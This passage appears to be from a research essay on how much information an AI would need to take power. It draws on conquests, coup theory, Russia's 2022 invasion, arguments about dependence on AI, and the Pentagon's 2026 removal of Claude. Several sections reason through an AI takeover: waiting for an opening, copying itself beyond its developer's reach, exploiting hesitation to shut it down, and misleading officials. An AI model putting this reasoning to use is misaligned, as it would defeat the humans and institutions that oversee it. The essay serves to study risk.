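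Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later failed in an expedition to Florida. He landed in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. They lost contact with their ships, ran out of food and tried to escape along the coast on improvised boats. Four of them reached Mexico eight years after the landing.

Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, and repeatedly took local chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done with the Inca emperor. The hostages got him food and porters but not control of a kingdom, because each chief commanded only a limited territory. His main interpreter was Juan Ortiz, a Spaniard who had lived among the people of Florida for about a decade. After Ortiz died, the expedition relied on a much worse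 interpreter and often lost its way. De Soto died in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico the following year.

So skill and a willingness to improvise were not enough. In Mexico and Peru the invaders could use the hierarchy they found without understanding it in detail, because its officials already knew how to collect tribute and pass on orders. De Soto found no hierarchy on that scale, and needed far more local knowledge to achieve much less. A modern state resembles the Aztec and Inca empires more than the chiefdoms of Florida, which helps Kokotajlo's argument. But modern states divide authority among courts, parliaments, ministries and regional governments, so capturing one leader might achieve less than it did in Peru.

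Earlier failures also did little harm to later conquistadors, because their opponents seldom heard about them. Pizarro could take Atahualpa hostage in 1532 with much the same trick Cortés had used thirteen years earlier, apparently because nobody had told the Inca court what had happened in Mexico. An AI's failed attempt would probably be reported worldwide within hours, and later AIs would face people who had studied the attempt.

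### Coups as coordination games

Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The would-be ruler has to offer a better "Schelling point" than any rival, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight. Political scientists have found something similar in coups, with hundreds of cases to study instead of three.

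In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is closer to a coordination game, in which each person mainly wants to end up on the same side as everyone else. Two older accounts treat it as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as an election, in which officers support the side they agree with. Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they backed whoever they thought would win.

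Singh uses a standard game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the version below, which uses invented payoffs, the first officer wants the plot to succeed and the second wants the government to survive. If they choose different sides, their soldiers may shoot at each other, which both officers consider much worse than joining the side they like less. The first number in each cell is the first officer's payoff.

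| | Second officer backs the plot | Second officer backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **First officer backs the plot** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **First officer backs the government** | −10, −10 | 1, 2 |

The two stable outcomes are that both officers back the plot or both back the government. In each case, neither officer gains by switching sides alone. The officers' expectations, rather than the payoffs, determine which outcome occurs.

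If the second officer thinks the first will back the plot with probability *p*, then backing the plot is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10 to the second officer, and backing the government is worth −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 12*p*. The second officer does better by backing the plot once *p* exceeds 12/23, or about 52 per cent. The same calculation for the first officer gives 11/23, or about 48 per cent. Although the two have opposite preferences, nearly the same belief is enough to make either of them back the plot. If the payoff from a clash were 0 instead of −10, the thresholds would be 67 and 33 per cent, and their preferences would matter far more. The result with the −10 payoff fits what Singh heard in Ghana, and it may also explain why coups are rarely bloody.

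Predicting the result of the game takes very little information. The number of tanks on each side matters only if it influences *p*. But *p* is hard to know, because officers have every reason to hide it and it depends on what each thinks the other is thinking. It can also change quickly: if *p* is 50 per cent, a rumour that raises it to 53 per cent is enough to turn a loyal officer into a supporter of the plot. In terms of the four quantities introduced earlier, a coup involves few facts, but they have to be very fresh.

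The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 failed even though the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin's side and the support of the top of the armed forces. Someone relying on an exact count of tanks would have predicted the wrong winner. Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were old, isolated and losing their troops. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, cancelled an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

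Singh's reviewers accept the general idea but think he takes it too far. Orbach objects that seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana, and that ideology mattered a great deal in two earlier coups. In Germany on 20 July 1944, both plotters and loyalists assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. Many officers wavered in the early afternoon, when nobody was sure whether the bomb had killed him, and supporters began to desert after the radio announced that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers seemed ready to side with the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them.

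These cases limit Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but they are compatible with the coordination game. In both, a shared belief about who deserved obedience meant that one fact decided what everyone did. Someone who understood the ideology and knew that fact could have predicted the outcome. In the plot against Hitler, the fact was whether he was alive, and knowing every regiment's position would not have made up for getting it wrong.

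In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist at Rutgers University, raises the possibility that plotters can convince others they will win only if the government has already lost its legitimacy. She also points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana that nearly succeeded in the confusion, then collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Expectations about who will win may therefore depend on loyalties that took years to form, and a planner who overlooked those loyalties would misjudge how easily expectations could shift.

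### How often coups succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, combined fourteen earlier datasets, checked the events against news reports, and counted 457 attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. The rate ranged from 33 per cent in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56 per cent in Asia. Attempts became rarer after the 1960s, but 12 of the last 18 in the dataset succeeded. These totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

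That success rate is high for such a dangerous undertaking, but it overstates a plotter's chances because it leaves out plots that never became open attempts. Powell and Thyne excluded these because they are hard to verify and because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate register that runs from 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Success is 54 per cent of the attempts but only 41 per cent if the conspiracies count as failures. Both calculations omit plots that nobody discovered. Many plotters also presumably act only when they have reason to expect support, so the rate would be lower for a plotter who acted without knowing how the army felt.

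More importantly, the people who carry out coups are insiders. Powell and Thyne's definition covers only attempts by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" and excludes invasions, rebellions and popular uprisings. A colonel who joins a plot has spent decades learning which commanders trust each other and whose orders people ignore, so he may need to learn little more on the day. Singh's finding that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones is consistent with this, although senior officers' greater authority and better connections could also explain it.

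Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the Chilean coup of September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent, but he could do little to stop the armed forces from turning against him. Chin thinks an autonomous AI could conceivably bring about something similar through remote coordination. But the Chilean generals belonged to the institution whose loyalties they had to judge, which weakens the comparison. An AI would have to get that knowledge from records and conversations, or from human insiders with their own reasons to help.

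### Russia's false picture of Ukraine

Cortés won despite knowing little, whereas the Russian government invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after studying it for decades and failed to take Kyiv. The most detailed accounts of Russia's planning come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) based *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* on captured Russian orders and the records of Ukraine's General Staff. They call their report testimony, not academic scholarship, and two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. Their account of what Russian leaders believed is therefore an inference by the other side, though it draws on unusually good documents.

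Russia planned to invade Ukraine over ten days and be ready to annex it by August. The plan rested on four main assumptions: that speed would make any foreign response irrelevant, that removing Ukraine's leaders would free pro-Russian Ukrainians to speak up, that control of heating, electricity and money would keep an apathetic majority quiet, and that the Russian army would beat the Ukrainian army in battle. Planners also assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops.

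This happened even though Russia had plenty of reports. The FSB, Russia's security service, enlarged its planning section for Ukraine from about two dozen people to more than 200 and had agents at senior levels of the Ukrainian state. It also commissioned surveys, which described a population that distrusted its leaders and cared mainly about the economy. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* concludes that this research made the country look vulnerable to subversion. The most important question was whether Ukrainians would fight, and the correct answer was publicly available. Nine days before the invasion, Watling and Reynolds (2022) wrote in *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* that if Russia invaded, "Ukrainians will fight".

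The Kremlin's picture of Ukraine was wrong largely because the people who supplied it had reasons to distort it. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) conclude in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* that Russia's agents exaggerated their influence. Former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow also had a clear motive for encouraging an invasion. Senior intelligence officers recommended waiting until the summer because the necessary conditions weren't in place, but the government went ahead. Watling and colleagues infer that it had ordered the services to prepare an occupation by a deadline, not to judge whether one would work. Cortés also relied on others for information, but the Tlaxcalans would suffer themselves if they misled him about the Aztecs, whereas a paid agent in Kyiv could keep collecting money until someone tested his claims.

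Secrecy made matters worse because few people who might have spotted a mistake saw the plan. A very small group wrote it, and even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of it only days beforehand. The secrecy also helped Russia achieve surprise and a 12 to 1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv. Any conspirator faces this trade-off, and an AI that hid its intentions from people could not ask them what it had overlooked. It might do better than the Kremlin by having copies of itself criticise the plan, but the copies would tend to overlook the same things.

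Zabrodskyi and colleagues nevertheless think the plan could have worked if Russian forces had carried it out competently, and that it came closer to success than most people realise. In southern Ukraine, speed let Russia take control of territory without popular support. They think the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the lack of any alternative course of action. They found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong.

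A fallback can improve a plan's chances as much as a large amount of extra information. Suppose a plan rests on four independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true. If all four have to hold, the plan has a 41 per cent chance of working (0.8⁴). If it can survive any one of them being false, the chance rises to 82 per cent. To reach 82 per cent without a fallback, the planners would have to be 95 per cent sure of every assumption. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and Russia's assumptions were not independent.

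The collapse of Russia's agent networks also fits Singh's account of coups. Many of the agents had no loyalty to Russia and worked for money, or thought they were helping a Ukrainian official. When Russian troops failed to take their objectives, many agents froze or broke off contact. Where Russian troops held the ground, enough people collaborated for Russia to keep control. Watling and colleagues think the networks' unreliability would have mattered much less if the army had won its first battles. Moscow was counting on Ukrainians to treat the outcome as settled, but they could see from the fighting around Kyiv that it wasn't.

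### When little information is enough

People who took power without knowing much tended to face divided opponents and a slow response, and to have available allies and room to recover from mistakes. The table compares three cases.

| Condition | Mexico, 1519–1521 | A typical successful coup | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided opponents | Yes: many cities resented Aztec rule | Yes: officers are unsure of one another | Much less than Russia expected |
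| Available allies | Tens of thousands of warriors | Officers who join the likely winner | Some, mostly where Russian troops were in control |
| Room to recover | Ten months between Cortés's flight from the capital and the final assault | Almost none | None in the plan for Kyiv, though Russia later concentrated on the Donbas |
| Slow response | The emperor let the Spaniards into his capital | Defenders hesitate until the result seems clear | Ukraine mobilised as the Russian advance stalled |

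None of these cases clearly shows an outsider winning with both poor information and no chance to recover from mistakes. Coup plotters can succeed without that chance, but their inside knowledge compensates for it. Cortés lacked such knowledge and had time to make serious mistakes and learn from them.

An AI's opponents would probably be divided. Governments compete with one another, as do AI companies, and some of them might welcome help against a rival. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. In that scenario, humans would do most of the fighting and supply most of the local knowledge.

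It is much more doubtful that an AI would have room to recover from a failure. After his defeat in 1520, Cortés still had an army and a friendly city to shelter in. If a company discovered that a model on its servers was plotting, it could shut the model down or retrain it, and the model would get no second attempt. A system that had already copied itself to computers outside the company's reach would be more able to recover. This condition therefore depends more on computer security than on how well an AI understands the world. The less room to recover an AI had, the more it would need to know before it acted, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to wait.

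It is also uncertain whether the response would be slow. News travels much faster than it did in 1519, and outsiders can intervene quickly. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in late 2025, regional forces and the Nigerian air force helped to defeat them, ADF Magazine reports. But people who know about a threat may still be slow to act on it. Shutting down a widely used AI system might require several companies and governments to act together, and each might hesitate to accept the losses alone. They would face a coordination problem much like that of Singh's officers, and an AI could benefit from their hesitation without having caused it.

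How much information a takeover needs depends most on its allies. An AI wouldn't need an interpreter, as Cortés needed Malintzin, but it would need people or organisations that knew things it didn't. Openly recruiting them would risk exposure. Cortés had to win over the Tlaxcalans before they would tell him what they knew about the Aztecs, whereas an AI already working inside a ministry would read the ministry's records as part of its job.

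## The case that governments and firms would supply the information themselves

Many people who expect AI systems to end up in power agree with sceptics that running a country takes an enormous amount of current information, but they don't think an AI would have to gather it itself. Grid operators, banks, hospitals and armies already collect most of it, and they have ordinary commercial and military reasons to share it with software that helps them use it.

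### Connection, competition and the cost of withdrawal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Takeover Not Required* in a series whose essays give their authors' own views. The essay is mainly about control of infrastructure, but a system that controls infrastructure also gets information about it, since it can't balance supply and demand on a power grid without knowing both from minute to minute.

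According to this argument, people will connect AI to real-world systems because they benefit from doing so. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent, and people soon come to expect such gains. Developers routinely let models write and run code, often with only token oversight, although early safety researchers assumed they would keep powerful models off the open internet. Engineers elsewhere rush to connect each new release to their tools and databases. Customers also tend to pick the best model they can afford. So a future system capable enough to threaten humanity will probably be the most capable one available, and people will already have put it in charge of much of the economy.

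The next step in the argument is that checking the AI's work puts anyone who does it at a competitive disadvantage. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical pair of investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the advice blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

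How far this example generalises depends on how much checking slows people down. Suppose sound advice earns an average of *g* per trade, bad advice loses an average of *l* per trade, and checking removes all the losses but divides the number of trades by *m*. The firm that checks does better only if *g*/*m* is greater than *g* − *l*, which means *l* must exceed *g*(1 − 1/*m*). If checking reduces 1,000 trades a day to 10, *m* is 100, and checking is worthwhile only if bad advice would wipe out more than 99 per cent of the gains. A military staff that makes a few large decisions a week might lose only a fifth of its output by checking them (*m* = 1.25), so it would do better to check if errors would wipe out more than 20 per cent of the gains.

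Competition should therefore discourage checking much more where decisions are small and numerous than where they are few and serious. That limits MIRI's claim, but competitors respond only to losses that have already happened. An AI that gave excellent advice for years while waiting for an opportunity would have caused almost no losses, so a firm that kept checking it would look wasteful the whole time.

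The last step in the argument is that the access would be hard to take back. People could physically switch off the servers, but they would have to agree to do it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Withdrawing access also does more harm as AI improves. If a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200, removing the AI would look like letting 100 patients a week die rather than returning to normal.

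The Edison story is weak evidence, because hardly anyone thought the tribute was necessary. In early 2020 many governments closed schools, borders and large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost, because they believed in the danger. MIRI's essay anticipates this kind of reply and says that getting people to agree on the danger is the hard part, since some reasonable-sounding experts will always think one more step is safe. That seems right while a threat is still ambiguous, but less clearly so once it has hurt people.

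### Depending on AI for defence

Ajeya Cotra expects dependence on AI for a different reason, self-protection. In *Could a company overpower nations*, a 2026 essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares AI to cars, which police need to catch criminals who have them. Software developers already need AI to find flaws as fast as attackers can. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and police against assassination by drone. Eventually every country's armed forces would be "wholly dependent" on AI to protect them from everyone else's.

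This would make withdrawal harder than in MIRI's hospital example, because if one country gave up AI, it would lose its defences while its rivals kept theirs. It would also give the AI excellent information, because defending a network or tracking hostile drones requires current data.

Cotra sees two ways this could go wrong. First, developers will probably train the American and Chinese military systems in broadly similar ways, so both might be misaligned, and they might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed. Together they would have both sides' secrets. Second, one company might pull far ahead. If AI capability on some measure doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of about 1.7. If AI-run research shortened the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would be a factor of about 90. Governments might then have no other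 system strong enough to check the leading company's. If that company had trained its system to obey the chief executive, Cotra thinks the effect would resemble a government staffed by foreign double agents.

Cotra also considers a company that uses its best system only internally. This is a problem for MIRI's first step, which assumes that the most capable system is also the most widely used. An internal system would learn a great deal about AI research, but armies would not send it their supply records. Cotra proposes, among other remedies, making companies sell any model they use internally. That would make it harder for one firm to get far ahead, but it would also encourage more institutions to connect the strongest model to their data.

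In a passage that Steckler quotes, Cotra describes a stage before this dependence in which rogue agents take control of the AI company and the development of its later systems. Before any ministry installed a model, the agents could then know how the company had trained and monitored it. The passage comes from an essay on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### Weapons and whole societies

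*Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that Steckler cites as a summary of the field, is about autonomous weapons. In the usual form of this scenario, armed forces acquire these weapons for ordinary military reasons, and the AI systems that run them later turn them against their owners. Those systems would already have detailed information about the weapons, because software can't direct a thousand drones without data on each one's location and remaining charge, and the images from its cameras. They would have much less information about forces that people still operate themselves, which will be most forces for some time if Steckler is right about how slowly armies replace equipment.

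*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI having to plan it. These systems have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need shrinks, and people lose the influence that came with it. Elections and consumer choice may continue but matter less. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others, for instance when companies that hardly need workers spend their profits on changing the law.

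Gradual disempowerment requires the least knowledge from any single AI system. A market can set the price of bread without anyone knowing every farmer's costs, and thousands of separate AI systems could similarly run a society without any of them understanding all of it. But if a few owners of AI companies ended up with the power, everyone else would have lost control to those owners rather than to AI.

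The table compares the four arguments. Its entries are partly inferences from the work each argument has the AI doing.

| Argument | What the AI would know | Who would supply it | When it would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeover Not Required* | The state of grids, payments, stocks and hospitals | Companies and public services | Preparing, and holding power afterwards |
| Cotra on dependence | Software flaws, fraud, and the positions of friendly and hostile forces | Police, auditors and armed forces | Preparing and seizing |
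| Killer robots | The position, condition and sensor data of each weapon | The armed forces that own them | Seizing |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | What people buy, believe, owe and want, spread over many systems | Everyone, through daily use | Holding, since there is no separate seizure |

### From access to understanding

An institution can use an AI without giving it the permissions it would need to understand the institution, and these arguments give this possibility little attention. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official for whom work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, had no programming interface and couldn't read the official's inbox. The official also couldn't build agents on it. CNAS reported that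 users had built many agents there, so permissions may vary between users, or people may mean different things by "agent".

CNAS's other figures also suggest rather shallow access. They work out to only six or seven documents per user in about six months, far short of a continuously updated view of the department.

Separate networks divide the information further. The Pentagon uses commercial models in classified systems and on unclassified platforms such as GenAI.mil, and Vincent notes that suppliers and security levels differ across these systems. Copies of a model on different networks would see different documents despite having the same training. Even on a single network, a thousand copies that have each read one report don't share that information unless something combines what they read.

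Most of these barriers are policies, and people are trying to remove them. The official who complained about GenAI.mil wanted it to have more access. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive many internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The website still says that adoption could stay confined to a handful of offices.

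Records that don't connect are harder to fix. Two databases may use different names for the same unit, or list the same truck in different places because one database is a month out of date. An AI might be very good at reconciling such records, as Fighter Command's filter room was at reconciling radar reports. But somebody has to give it access to both databases, and it can't recover a fact that neither contains.

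Records can also be false because someone benefits from the error. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, told the BBC in 2021 that most of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the government's books did not exist, and that generals had invented them to collect their pay. An AI with complete access to the payroll would have greatly overestimated the size of these forces. It might have noticed the fraud by comparing the payroll with records of food and fuel deliveries, unless someone had falsified those too. Officers who knew an AI was reading all their files would also have more reason to keep sensitive conversations out of them. People's loyalties, which matter most in a political seizure, are among the facts least likely to be recorded.

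An AI can also misread good data or invent something. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), an opinion piece, relays a CNN report that the US military scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were reportedly already in the air when human intelligence exposed the claim as a hallucination. Access to military systems had not given the AI a correct picture, but people still came close to acting on the false one. An AI that wanted to mislead a government would need to know what officials would believe and what they could check, but not everything the government knew.

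Timing also limits the value of supplied information. It is most useful while the AI is preparing and nobody suspects anything. Once a seizure begins, the owners of the data can cut the AI off, just when its information is going out of date fastest. Supplied information therefore helps during the seizure only if people fail to notice what is happening or can't bring themselves to cut the AI off.

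### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to disconnect Claude, an Anthropic AI model that its armed forces relied on. According to DW, Anthropic had until then been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the military used Claude to analyse intelligence through the Maven system.

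The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to allow all lawful uses. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 27 February President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to switch to another provider, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, by 2 September.

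Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified military networks, Scientific American reported. Installing a replacement took much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

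On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. According to a Taiwanese news report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining uses were outside Maven. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools aren't plug and play and are painful to remove once integrated. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that some users preferred the new models, though he had an obvious interest in presenting it as a success.

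The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, about seven months after the March order and a month past its deadline. Nobody explained the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

The courts disagreed about the government's methods. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the supply-chain label in March. In August she ruled that the government could not legally impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising it (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani,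 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions. That fear is a milder form of Cotra's worry about an army whose AI answers to a company.

MIRI's essay predicts that deciding to withdraw will be the slow part. Here the Pentagon decided a day after Anthropic's refusal, and the removal took seven months. The Pentagon could decide quickly because it has a chain of command, but nobody can order a whole economy to stop using a model. The removal took so long partly because the Pentagon chose to replace Claude without interrupting its work. It could presumably have disconnected Claude much sooner if it had been willing to do without it. Instead, it kept using Claude in a war after its own leaders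 had formally called the product a significant risk, which is close to what MIRI's essay would predict.

More importantly, the Pentagon replaced one AI with others. In the hospital example, suppose a second AI would save 190 lives a week instead of 200. Switching to it would mean 10 more deaths a week, while giving up AI would mean 100 more. Over 30 weeks, roughly as long as the Pentagon took, that is 300 more deaths compared with 3,000. MIRI's essay notes that AI makes it cheaper to change software, so leaving a supplier may get easier even as leaving AI altogether gets harder. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can drop a supplier, but hardly any evidence about whether it could do without AI.

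Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon should use several. Using several protects the Pentagon if a company refuses its terms or falls behind, but much less if all the models share a flaw. Cotra fears this kind of shared flaw when developers use similar training methods. No one reported that Claude tried to prevent its own removal, so the case isn't evidence of how hard it would be to remove a system that did.

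### When dependence becomes dangerous

Hospitals depend completely on electricity, but few people think of this as a loss of control, because hospitals have backup generators and test them, and electricity has no aims of its own. An institution that depends on AI could seek similar reassurance by switching the AI off for a day to see what still works. Using several suppliers helps only if the institution also practises working without all of them, in case they share a flaw.

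People can also catch an AI's errors more easily when they have another source of information. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, describes AI systems that filter the information reaching commanders and shape the options they are offered. People discovered the error about the Chinese ship because human intelligence reached them separately. They might have missed it if the same AI had also been summarising the human intelligence.

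Withdrawal works only if people can notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI's position becomes irreversible. Seven months might be fast enough against gradual disempowerment over decades, but it would be too slow against a seizure as quick as a coup. Only immediate disconnection would help then, and an institution will hesitate to disconnect a system it has never practised working without.

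Finally, the risk depends on whether any one system can combine information from different institutions and act on it. A country could use AI in every office and still be fairly safe in this respect if the copies couldn't pool their information or give orders. A single system that read reports from the army, the police and the central bank, and also sent out their instructions, would be much more dangerous, even if far fewer people used it.

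## How much sensing and analysis a military campaign uses, and what AI has changed

An AI system that received all of an army's data would also inherit the gaps and mistakes in it. Armies have often failed to find what they were looking for, and at other times have collected far more data than they could study. No single published statistic covers all the information a campaign needs, but there are statistics for parts of it, such as the number of flights in a search, the number of people choosing targets, and the volume of imagery that arrives each day. These statistics show what armies used, which may be more than they needed. They come from wars, so they are mainly relevant to takeover by open force.

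### The search for Scuds in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from launchers that could drive away afterwards. The US-led coalition controlled the air, and American satellites could detect the heat of a launch. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a study the US Air Force commissioned after the war, counted roughly 1,500 strikes against Scud launchers and related sites. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces about 20 more, but the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the reported kills were probably decoys or ordinary vehicles such as fuel trucks.

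The coalition often knew roughly where a missile had come from, but not where the launcher had gone. Crews could leave a site within about ten minutes. At 30 miles an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 79 square miles after ten minutes of driving and within 707 square miles after half an hour, because the search area grows with the square of the time. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 launches, but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

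The search still had some effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day at first and only one or two a day later, probably in part because the crews had to spend more time hiding. So a force with poor information about its enemy can still make that enemy less active, which might be enough for an AI during a seizure of power lasting a few days. But the opponent would still have its hidden weapons when the search stopped.

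### More images than analysts

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military's cell for urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff. Experts widely consider it the most efficient such cell in US military history, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In later fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone ever watching the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

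CSIS gives a commercial example of the same problem. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365) to keep up. But that figure covers everything the satellites collected, and no campaign needs all of it viewed. Much of the Earth's surface is empty ocean or looks the same as it did the day before. An army that already knew which twenty ports mattered could ignore almost everything else.

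Military analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it, according to a 2026 interview with Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to its forces. If that is right, a perfect image-reading program would have saved them only 3 per cent of their time. A program that made gathering the data ten times faster would have cut 100 hours of work to 12.7 (9.7 for gathering and 3 for analysis), making the whole job nearly eight times faster.

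### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, speeds up both parts of the job. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and people review the labels. The system also shows friendly forces, suggests which of them could carry out a strike, and lets the user order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since grown significantly. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

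In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 cell with about 20 people instead of 2,000. If Cukor's percentages apply to the 2003 cell, even eliminating data gathering would still have left 3 per cent of the work, or 60 people's worth, so analysis must also have become at least three times faster.

The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much labour Maven saves. It comes from an exercise with practice targets, and Probasco relied largely on interviews with people who had built or used the system. The 20 people also depended on many others outside the room, including at least 21 software and AI companies. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and that they worked with its developers to improve it. Some of the labour has therefore moved from the targeting cell to its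 suppliers. But even a tenfold saving would be very large.

Maven had its first big test in a new war on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. Maven's language model at the time was Claude, made by Anthropic, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

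Army leaders want to go faster still. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision.

Faster analysis is also less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models are probably better, but they can't recognise something that no camera has captured. In an article that draws on Ukrainian drone makers, one of the newspaper's interviewees said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

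### How quickly information goes out of date

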